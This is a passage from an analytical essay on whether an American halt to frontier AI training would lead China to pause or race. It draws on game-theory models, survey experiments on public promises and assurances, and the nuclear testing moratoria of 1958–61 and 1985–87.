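A statute is also a more credible commitment in countries where legislators, courts and opposition parties can obstruct a leader who changes course. In a one-party state such as China, leaders who wanted to repeal a law would rarely meet such obstruction. A Chinese statute with the same wording as an American one would therefore be weaker evidence that the halt would last, and American negotiators would have reason to ask for something more in return, such as inspections or chips in escrow. Chinese negotiators might reply that an American law lasts only until voters elect a Congress and president who want to repeal it.

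## What models of technology races predict when one side stops

A rival that believes the other side has halted could stop too, or use the time to catch up and pull ahead. Game theorists study such choices with simple models, called games, in which each side's payoff depends on what both sides do. Most arguments about AI races rest on one of two games.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, even though both would rather both stop than both race. A government that thinks it is in this game will race against a halted rival, however strong the proof that the halt is real. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Mutual stopping and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

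Whether a halt is declared can matter a great deal in a stag hunt, because a declaration changes what the rival expects, but it matters very little in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect depends on which game the rival thinks it is playing. Washington could halt in the belief that both countries would prefer a mutual halt, while officials in Beijing thought they would gain by racing whether or not the United States stopped.

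### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented. Two states could each build a very powerful AI system, and building it first is worth 6. With probability p the builder loses control of the system, which costs both states 10. A pause that both states keep is worth 3 to each. If one state had certainly stopped, racing alone would be worth this much to the other:

6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p

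This is more than 3 when p is below about 19%, so a rival that thinks the danger is smaller than that will exploit the halt. Above 19%, it would rather join a guaranteed pause.

The rival can't be certain, however, that the other state's halt will hold. Let q be the probability it assigns to that, and suppose that being deceived while pausing is worth −4 to it. The expected value of pausing is then 3q − 4(1 − q), or 7q − 4. At p = 30%, racing is worth 1.2, so the rival pauses only if q exceeds about 74%.

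In the earlier belief-updating example, the rival's trust was 75% after a declared halt and 56% after an undeclared one. At 75%, pausing is worth 1.25 to the rival, slightly more than racing. At 56%, it is worth about −0.1, so the rival races.

| Rival's estimate of p | Value of racing alone | Trust needed before it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 2.8 | 97% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 86% |
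| 30% | 1.2 | 74% |
| 40% | −0.4 | 51% |
| 50% | −2.0 | 29% |

With these payoffs, declaring the halt changes the rival's decision only if the rival's estimate of the danger, p, is between about 30% and 38%. Below that range the rival trusts even a declared halt too little, and above it the rival trusts an undeclared halt enough. Raising the rival's estimate of p from 30% to 40% lowers the trust it needs by 23 points, more than the 19 points that declaring the halt adds.

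Among other simplifications, the example values racing at 1.2 for the rival even if the other state is secretly racing too, though the rival might well lose that race. If the loss of 4 already includes a 30% chance that the cheat loses control, and two racing states are equally likely to win, racing against a cheat is worth about −1.4. The trust needed for a pause then falls from 74% to 59%. The rival's trust is well above that threshold after a declared halt and just below it after an undeclared one.

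The rival also makes one irreversible choice in the model. If it could check on the other state and restart quickly, it might lose 2 instead of 4 when deceived, and it would pause once q reached 64%. But q should be lower than the 75% and 56% figures, which measured belief that a government was sincere. q is the belief that the government's halt will last, and even a sincere government can lose an election.

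### How much trust a pause needs

Published models differ widely on how much trust a state needs, mainly because they assume different payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, assigns a mutual pause a payoff of zero for both sides, since nothing happens. If winning has a payoff of W and losing control has a payoff of −D, the race becomes a stag hunt when the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if W and D are equal, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W.

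The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. The post uses this to argue against Hunter Ash, who had claimed on social media that the case for stopping fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". But a state past the crossover still needs to trust its rival. Under the post's payoffs, a state that sees a 20% chance of losing control, and thinks that would be nine times as bad as winning is good, should pause only if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. The worse it expects losing the race to be, the more confidence it needs. So Ash's fear of losing doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still prevent a pause.

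Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think much less trust would be enough. They accept, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the system was finished. The developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even a controlled system could give the few people who ran it enough power to overthrow their own government.

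They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. They therefore think that even verification that is far from perfect could support an agreement.

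Another example in the same paper gives a very different answer. In it, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with its survival would build even though it is 80% confident of Chinese restraint, because it would need to be more than 90% confident to stop. The first set of payoffs makes a shared pause five times as valuable as exploiting the other side's pause, while this example includes only the chance of disaster. A government's answer therefore depends a lot on whether it expects a shared pause to leave it better off than it is now or only to prevent a disaster.

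Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, try to avoid taking a side. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. The winner receives A and the other country B, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is below a half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

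(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4 and x is 0.25, that extra prize is 0.25 × (10 − 4) = 1.5. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared risk lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 1.5. Otherwise, they can settle on the baseline pace.

A country at the baseline pace is still building AGI, so no country in this model halts. If one side really halted and the other carried on, the halting side's chance of coming first would fall to almost nothing. Setting x to zero doubles the extra prize to 3. The model wasn't built for this case, but the result suggests that a rival would be more tempted to exploit a full stop than a slowdown.

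### When the leader stops and the laggard doesn't

Two identical countries are a poor likeness of a race with a clear leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint, work out separately when the leader and the laggard would pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none. They measure the cost of losing control, C, against a safe win worth 1. The laggard matches a leader's pause when

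C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control. P is the leader's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and it rises with the leader's lead in capability. B measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and it shrinks as states become less certain whether superintelligence can be built.

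Their formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-take-all race (W = 1) in which the states are fairly sure that superintelligence can be built.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance on equal terms | C at which the laggard stops if the leader has stopped | C at which the laggard stops even if the leader races | C at which the leader stops even if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
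| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 13.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 16.4 | 1.4 |

At a gap of 0.2, if both states put C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader stops on its own and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion, and it formalizes the fear that a rival will exploit a halt. The laggard's temptation to race grows with the gap, because a laggard far behind has little hope of winning if both sides are careful. The temptation shrinks when the technology is more uncertain. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the laggard's threshold for C at a gap of 0.2 from 3.6 to about 1.6.

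The table also shows when the laggard's knowledge of the halt matters. At the same gap, a laggard that puts C between 3.6 and 16.4 stops if it knows the leader has stopped, and races if it thinks the leader is still going. If the leader halted without declaring it and the laggard didn't notice, the laggard would keep racing. A laggard that puts C below 3.6 races in either case. In no case in the table does a laggard that would otherwise pause start racing because it learns of a halt.

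That result is reassuring, but it follows partly from the model's assumptions. Racing has only one speed, so a laggard that is already racing cannot respond to a halt by going faster. The two states also choose once and simultaneously, whereas a rival responds to a declared halt after it is announced. And "pausing" in the model means continuing development with the greatest care, so one state eventually wins even if both pause.

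*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the same researchers based on the preprint, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. If so, both governments' estimates of C are probably too low at present for a mutual pause, however a leader halted.

### Laggards that give up and laggards that catch up

In older models, states can speed up by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, each free to skimp on safety precautions to finish sooner. Extra teams and greater enmity between them increased the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill. The danger also increased when teams knew more about each other's capabilities, because they then took more risks. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how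 many precautions it would have to drop to get in front.

No team in this race model can stop, so the model's result about information applies only loosely to halts. Still, a close rival would learn from a public cap on training compute roughly how large an AI model it needs to overtake the leader. If the halt were undeclared, the rival would have to guess, and under the race model that uncertainty might make it more careful.

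Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. On the whole, races in their model were less risky when capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own. The exception was a race in which a small lead in performance greatly improved the chance of winning, which is how people who expect a decisive advantage from superintelligence see the AI race.

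In earlier work, a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety. An undeclared halt could cause this mistake. If Chinese officials assumed that American laboratories were still advancing in secret, they might cut corners on safety to keep up with programmes that had stopped months before.

In other cases, a state that learns it is far behind stops competing, and a halt by the leader could bring it back into the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a related kind of restraint, in which a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. A long halt by the leader could let the laggard catch up. The condition on hostility and capability is also hard to meet for AI, since many people in Washington would describe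 China as both very hostile and very capable.

The models' predictions depend on why the laggard behaves as it does. A halt gives it less reason to race if it was racing out of fear of the leader, but more reason if it was holding back because it couldn't win. Abraham and colleagues cite some evidence that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, an American halt might do little to reassure Beijing and could persuade it that the frontier was worth pursuing.

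The leader could try to remove that temptation by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact can enforce itself if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. A leader that halts alone while it negotiates narrows the gap, and may narrow it too far for the pact to hold. The two governments would also have to discuss what each is giving up, which is awkward for a state that denies it has halted.

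### What would speed a rival up, and what would slow it down

An American halt would have several effects on China at once, some pushing it to race and others to slow down. These effects depend to different degrees on whether the halt is declared.

| Channel | Likely effect on the rival | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | Faster, if winning now looks possible | The halt, though the rival must notice it |
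| The rival knows that the leader has stopped | Faster, if it wants to overtake | The declaration, or good intelligence |
| Researchers and investors leave | Faster, if they go to the rival | The halt, and how long they expect it to last |
| The rival has less to copy | Slower | The halt |
| The rival is less afraid of losing | Slower | The declaration, and whether the rival believes it |
| The rival learns why the leader stopped | Slower, if the reasons alarm it | The declaration, and the evidence published with it |

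Critics of a one-sided halt worry most about the follower closing the gap. If the follower keeps its pace, the leader loses a month of its lead for each month it halts alone. When the leader restarts, it has less time to work on safety before the follower passes it, and its lead may be too small to allow a second pause later, when the systems are more dangerous. A government could therefore use up its lead on an early halt that achieves little, then badly need that lead later. The loss is the same whether or not anyone declared the halt.

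The follower might also slow down, though, because companies that trail the frontier learn from the leader's published methods, train on the outputs of its models and sometimes steal from it. Katzke and Futerman warn that theft could let rivals close a gap quickly and cheaply, so an American project might help its adversaries. If half of the follower's progress came from copying, and the halt left it nothing new to copy from the first day, the follower would make only three months' worth of progress in a six-month halt. The leader would then lose three months of its lead instead of six.

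After the leader stops, a follower could spend months catching up with models that the leader had already released, so its progress would slow mostly near the end of a short halt. The gap would narrow despite this slowdown, because the follower would still be advancing.

These predictions depend on the size of the lead, which public rankings measure only roughly. The rankings compare released models, but the leader may have stronger unreleased ones, and part of the follower's score may reflect what it copied. Every country can download the trained parameters of open-weight models, so the leader's head start over both newcomers and its main rival is the gap between its private models and the best open-weight model. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it after a halt on training.

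Knowing that the leader has stopped could encourage a rival that wants dominance. The usual historical warning is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the United States had openly given up its own. If the halt is undeclared, a rival might take months to be sure of it, and acting on the assumption before then would be risky. But the delay would also postpone reassuring a rival that was willing to stop too. A government usually doesn't know which kind of rival it is facing, so it can't hide its halt from one and reveal it to the other.

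Researchers and investors would respond to how long they expected the halt to last. Under a statute with no end date, researchers would look for other work and investors for other companies. Under an affirmative safety requirement, both might wait, because the next application could succeed. Declaring the halt would therefore probably make people and money leave sooner, but much of both might not reach the rival. American researchers could face legal or personal obstacles to joining a Chinese laboratory, and many would rather join a safety team or move to a third country. That country could then become a competitor to both the United States and China.

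The most neglected effect of a halt may be on the rival's estimate of the danger, p, which mattered more in the worked example than the form of the halt. If the leader stops and publishes the test results that alarmed it, the rival may revise p upwards, even if it doubts that the halt will last, because the leader has worked with the most capable systems and loses the most by stopping. Under an undeclared halt, those results would probably stay in a regulator's confidential files. Publishing them has a drawback, because they would also be evidence of how powerful the system is.

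### If the race has a permanent winner

Governments often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. The Folk Theorem in game theory shows that players who care enough about the future can keep cooperating in a game that repeats indefinitely, even if a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for cheating.

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this reasoning fails for superintelligence. The first state to build it could gain a permanent advantage, leaving the loser unable to punish anyone. A player can also end the game by choosing to win it, so the temptation to cheat grows as the end approaches. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him as saying that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", which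 would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable. Ash adds that states can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so the victim can't retaliate.

The objection is strong against agreements that rely only on the threat of future punishment. Cooperation in a stag hunt doesn't depend on that threat. A state that would rather pause with its rival than race alone has no reason to cheat, even if there is no later round in which to punish it. The objection therefore depends on the states being in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the point in dispute.

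Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an ending doesn't rule out cooperation. Abraham and colleagues model a race that ends as soon as AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Let r be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and let T be what a country expects to gain from accelerating alone, after subtracting the shared risk. If countries choose one pace and stick to it, mutual care is stable when

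T × (1 − r)/r < G,

where G is how much more a country earns each round from mutual care than from accelerating alone. If T is 1 and nine rounds in ten pass without AGI, G has to exceed only 0.11. If half of them do, G has to exceed 1, and at one in five it has to exceed 4. A pause is much easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, then, and may become impossible just when people want it most. Effective halts would also raise r, because nobody would be approaching the finish, but a state that could finish quickly in secret would undo that. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

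Another reply, from a commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, is that the state that cheats might not win anything, because the AI systems could be the only winners. The commenter adds that a pause gives people time to improve their chances of staying in control. If so, a state that broke the pause early would be accepting worse odds than if it had waited.

The essay's calculation largely leaves out the risk that a state that cheats successfully loses control of what it builds. It reasons that no state can know how likely its rival is to cheat, so each should choose the option whose worst outcome it would regret least. The worst outcome is permanent subordination for a state that pauses, and a finite penalty for a state that is caught cheating. Including loss of control could easily reverse the ranking. The author replied that this risk makes the payoff from cheating uncertain but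 doesn't make cheating any easier to detect. He also worried that the states most willing to break a pause would be the most reckless. That seems right, and it makes misplaced trust worse than the 4 assigned to it in the worked example.

The winner's advantage also may not be permanent. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once with a plan it could never test in reality, while the defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still deter an invasion, and being deceived during a pause would do it less harm. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what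 they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear of permanent defeat could have the same effects as a justified one.

A state that expected permanent defeat might also attack to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions Aschenbrenner's apparent assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. If China would attack before the United States got there, racing alone is worth less to Washington than the value of superintelligence suggests, and a shared pause is worth more.

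The idea of a permanent winner can even be used to argue that the laggard should pause first. A laggard that is sure it can't win is still better off losing to a careful leader than to a hurried one. If it stops, the leader can slow down without fear of being overtaken, and both become less likely to die in an accident. This holds even if, as Yoder's work implies, a laggard's halt reveals little about its long-term aims, because the leader only has to see that nobody is close behind. An undeclared halt would be a poor way to show this unless the leader's intelligence services were very good.

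The argument requires an unusual laggard, one that is certain of losing, sees little value in coming second and prefers the leader's victory to a disaster that ruins them both. Under Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, laggards far behind seem the hardest to talk out of racing, since a gamble is their only real chance of winning. Progress may also come in jumps, so that neither side knows who is ahead. A few months of extra care might not be enough to make superintelligence controllable, and if the leader used those months to extend its lead instead, the laggard would have given up its bargaining position without gaining any safety.

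## What experiments show about public promises and reassurance

Theories of signalling and of races assume that voters punish a leader who breaks a promise, that rivals know this, and that restraint by one side makes the other more willing to hold back. Researchers have tested parts of this with survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of an invented story and then answer the same questions. The researchers assign the versions at random, so a large difference in the answers almost certainly comes from the difference in the story. The experiments most relevant to a halt mostly used American adults, and their stories were about armies and territory rather than AI.

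### Do voters punish a leader who breaks a promise of restraint?

Declaring a halt to frontier AI development makes it harder for a president to restart if voters would punish the reversal. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested a similar promise in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). In the summer of 2014, they had 2,226 Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the US president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and in others the president said the United States would stay out. The attack continued, and the president either kept to that position or reversed it. The table gives the share of respondents who approved of how the president handled the crisis.

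| What the president finally did | Had said so from the start | Had said the opposite | Had said the opposite, then cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept troops at home | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

In each row the president ends up doing the same thing, so the gap between columns is the drop in approval from having said something else before. Dropping a threat lowered approval by 22 points, and breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 19.

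In the last column, the president had new information about American interests and military experts agreed with the change of course, which removed nearly all of the penalty for breaking the promise to stay out. A president who wanted to end an AI halt could usually find something to cite, such as an intelligence report on Chinese data centres or a new safety technique, and the public couldn't check most of it. A public promise might therefore do little to constrain a president who has a plausible excuse, and Beijing would have to assume that Washington could find one.

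Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why voters were more forgiving of a broken promise to stay out than of a broken threat. Even when the story didn't mention new information, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume the president had some after going in than after backing down. They may also have read "stay out" as "stay out for now", whereas the threat spelled out what would trigger American action. If vagueness explains much of the difference, breaking a halt with a fixed end date or a named condition would lose a leader more public support than breaking one that lasts until a department is ready. Levy and colleagues left that test to later work.

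Even the 12-point penalty is in doubt. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 for *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). Respondents again punished a president who dropped a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent. Quek's 2017 experiment, however, did find a penalty for breaking a commitment to peace. Yoder draws on these studies, among others, to question whether assurances create audience costs, and adds that the experiments that found a penalty simulated acute crises, whereas states usually try to reassure each other over years.

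The promise in the 2014 experiment was also meant for Americans at least as much as for the invader, and nobody abroad had given anything up in return. In a reciprocal pause, a halt would be a promise to a rival, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking that kind of promise.

The penalty probably also depends on how many voters have made up their minds about AI. In *Promises or policies?*, Chaudoin ran an experiment on trade agreements and found that people with firm views for or against free trade reacted little to news that their leader had broken an agreement. Only people with no opinion on trade minded. If AI is similar, firm supporters of a halt would be angry about a restart whether or not anyone had promised to avoid it, and firm opponents would be pleased either way.

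### What a broken promise costs abroad

Other countries may also stop believing the promises of a government that restarts. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested this with 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Each read a scenario in which China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, either China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

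News of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though the fall for Japan could be due to chance.

Both versions of the story described the same build-up and differed only in the earlier promise. Similarly, American laboratories resume training at the end of either kind of halt, but foreigners can rarely point to a broken promise unless the halt was declared. If the result carries over, a state that ended a declared halt would lose noticeably more trust than one that ended an undeclared halt, and that prospect should make the declaration believable. The effect was larger for a rival, which also helps, because the United States and China would be judging each other as rivals.

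Governments may well react differently from the survey's respondents. The commitments in the story were broad slogans, and Takei thought respondents were unlikely to know about them already. Officials in Beijing would know exactly what an American halt had promised, and might never have trusted it enough to feel deceived. Takei's respondents still wanted to cooperate with the offending country on shared concerns. That weakens the penalty for cheating, but it also means that one broken promise need not rule out a later agreement on AI if both governments see the danger as shared.

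In an earlier experiment, reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a hypothetical confrontation in which China made a demand of the United States and promised restraint if it complied. They varied China's power and its past record. According to Takei, news that China had broken its word in a different dispute lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.30 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 8% of the scale's range. The effect for China in Takei's experiment was 13%, and neither effect is large enough to turn firm trust into firm distrust.

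When the story made China stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. By the same logic, the country with the longest lead in AI would have the hardest time convincing others that it won't exploit that lead. This weakens the argument that a halt by the leader is more informative than one by the laggard. But the respondents were judging a promise that came with a demand. A leader that halts has already given something up, and the experiment didn't test whether that would offset the distrust.

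A record of restraint made China's assurances more credible, and Takei notes that Cebul and colleagues found no sign that this depended on China's power. No state has a record of halting frontier AI, so officials would have to judge a state by its record in other fields. Cebul and colleagues recall that before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011. Survey respondents know only the record they are given, while foreign ministry officials can choose from decades of cases and probably remember those that ended badly.

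### Do rivals read a costly signal as the sender intends?

A government may give up a great deal to show that it is sincere and still fail to convince its rival. Quek found evidence of this in a 2016 study of games played for real incentives, one online and one in a laboratory with a sample from MIT. Some senders were more resolved, meaning they had more reason to stand firm, and a sender could pay to back up a threat. In theory only the resolved senders would pay, so receivers should have taken payment as proof of resolve. Resolved senders were more likely to pay, but receivers backed down about equally often whether or not the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing still deterred 51% of the receivers online and 56% at MIT.

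The payment was small, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a halt would cost a government far more. But in the later survey comparing four kinds of cost, Quek found that tied hands and installments added little even at a cost of 10. Compared with a free threat, tied hands raised the rating by 0.46 points on a 0-to-6 scale, about half the gain from sunk costs. Installments raised it by 0.35, which could easily have been chance.

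This is discouraging for both forms of halt, because the monthly losses from either are installment costs, and it doesn't clearly favour a declaration. But the comparison between tied hands and sunk costs is loose, because respondents already rated free threats about a point higher in the tied-hands version, which left less room for those ratings to rise. Respondents also read about the installments only once, before the sender had paid any. By the tenth month of a halt, a rival would have seen nine months of losses, which might impress it more than a promise to bear them.

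Rivals seem to understand the political risk of breaking one's word. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 American adults in October 2025 to imagine that another country objected to a US military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions, its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think the country's people would approve of the leader in these versions than when the leader had made no threat.

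The drop was 27 points when the story described the country as a democracy and 30 when it described it as a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Americans might therefore believe a public promise by China's leaders about as much as one by an elected government. That is some evidence against the view that declarations bind democracies more. But the respondents were judging a leader's spoken threat rather than a statute, and the experiment didn't ask whether they expected people to punish a leader for abandoning restraint.

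Political leaders may pay less attention to public promises than survey respondents do. Takei, Moon and Imada cite historical studies that found Nikita Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously during the Cuban Missile Crisis, even though President Kennedy had committed himself on television. They also cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs than on an adversary's signals. If leaders in Beijing already thought Washington wanted to hold China back, they could see a declared halt as a trick to make China stop.

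Some evidence suggests that officials and the public reason in similar ways. Takei and colleagues point to a 2021 study of resolve in which results from the American public largely held for members of Israel's parliament. They also list experiments in China which suggest that leaders there face audience costs too, although Chinese citizens who disapprove of a leader in a survey can't vote that leader out. Neither finding settles how the Chinese leadership would interpret an American halt, because its members deliberate in private with intelligence reports and would bear the consequences of a mistake.

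### Does restraint bring restraint in return?

A rival might believe that a halt is real and still decide to race. In the experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, Americans were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both its threat and its assurance, so a credible assurance can change what people want their government to do. But they were giving in to a threat of punishment, whereas a state that answers a halt with its own gives up a possible advantage without anyone forcing it to.

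Laboratory games about cooperation are more encouraging. Players who can send each other free, unenforceable messages often promise to cooperate and then keep their word, partly because they dislike letting the other person down. This is a reason to announce restraint rather than leave the other side to infer it. Whether the result applies to governments is much less clear, because they could gain far more by cheating than a laboratory player can, and could let an agency break the promise and then blame it.

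None of these experiments varied whether a state announced its restraint or left its rival to infer it. To test that, researchers could tell American respondents that no Chinese company had trained a larger frontier model for nine months, and tell Chinese respondents the same about American companies. One group would read that the legislature had ordered a halt. A second would read that no company had met a safety rule and that the government had never mentioned a halt. A third would read about the same rule, but also that the government had privately told its rival that the rule was meant to stop development. The researchers would need to vary the quality of the evidence that training had stopped separately. Otherwise, respondents might trust the declared halt more only because they were surer that it existed.

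Respondents would then choose whether their own country should stop, continue at its present pace or speed up. Asking only whether they support matching the halt would not distinguish a rival that ignores it from one that exploits it. The question should also specify what each side can check. If a poll asks whether people would support a pause if China paused too, they don't have to decide whether China really has paused, which is the hardest part. In a later stage, development would resume, and respondents would rate how much they believed the other state's next promise.

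Takei calculates that a researcher needs about 392 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. Detecting whether a declaration raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations more among Chinese respondents than among Americans would take about 784 people in each group, because the researcher would be comparing two differences.

In a laboratory version, two people would play for money, investing in a race over many rounds. A player could announce a stop, stop without saying so, or be prevented by chance from investing for a few rounds. The rival would see only a noisy measure of progress and could confuse a deliberate stop with a chance interruption. The experimenter could set the payoffs to make the game either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and test whether announcing a stop matters only in the stag hunt, as theory predicts.

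Teams of serving or former officials could play a similar game. They would be closer to the people who would make the decision, but it would be hard to find enough of them. With twenty teams facing a declared halt and twenty facing an undeclared one, a researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, far larger than most of the effects in the surveys. The teams' recorded discussions might be more useful than their final choices, since the recordings would show whether officials noticed the undeclared halt and what they thought had caused it.

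## How rivals responded to openly declared halts

Governments have openly halted nuclear tests, biological weapons programmes and anti-satellite tests, and historians know roughly how their rivals responded. Those rivals had their own security at stake, unlike people answering a survey. A halt to nuclear testing is the closest parallel to a halt in frontier AI training, because a country that stops testing keeps its existing warheads but finds it much harder to develop better ones. A country that stopped frontier training would likewise keep its existing models.

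### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. It had finished an unusually intense test series only days earlier, and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that Moscow had promised "in bold headlines" not to test again, then added "in small type" that it might if the American series went ahead. The Soviet government gave up little by halting just after a series, so Eisenhower had good reason to discount the offer.

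*Memorandum of Conference with the President*, written by Goodpaster, records a White House meeting in August 1958 at which one of Eisenhower's advisers pointed out that a nine-month halt to nuclear testing would look like a gap between two test series. On August 22 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Secretary of State Dulles said in *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* that the halt could then continue year by year if the two sides made satisfactory progress on installing an inspection system.

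Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer to work out what inspectors could detect. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), they concluded that seismic, acoustic, radio and radioactivity sensors, combined with on-site inspections, could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.) American weapons scientists who opposed a ban then published ways to muffle underground tests, and the administration struggled to answer them.

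Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union had kept testing for several days after negotiations opened on October 31. This breached the condition of the American offer, but Eisenhower continued the halt, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then tested no nuclear weapons for almost three years.

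Commitments to halt nuclear testing loosened over time. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower let the formal American promise lapse on December 31, 1959, and promised only to give notice before testing again. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The United States had made its halt conditional only on Soviet restraint, but the Soviet Union had promised in 1959 not to test as long as the Western powers didn't, and it could count France as one of them.

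The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded its first device two days later. The first American test followed on September 15. (UNIDIR puts the American resumption first, but these dates show the opposite.) By UNIDIR's count, the Soviet Union conducted 93 atmospheric tests from September 1961 to the end of 1962, and the United States 39. The moratorium did not cover preparations, and a series as large as the Soviet one takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while diplomats were still talking.

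### Gorbachev's halt of 1985 to 1987

In the summer of 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing in early August, and invited the United States to join. The United States never did, but he extended the halt several times, and it lasted 19 months.

Gorbachev also made this halt easier to check than any before it. UNIDIR reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons and compared the signals with those of a small earthquake. They found that stations in the region could detect even a muffled one-kiloton nuclear explosion and tell it apart from an earthquake.

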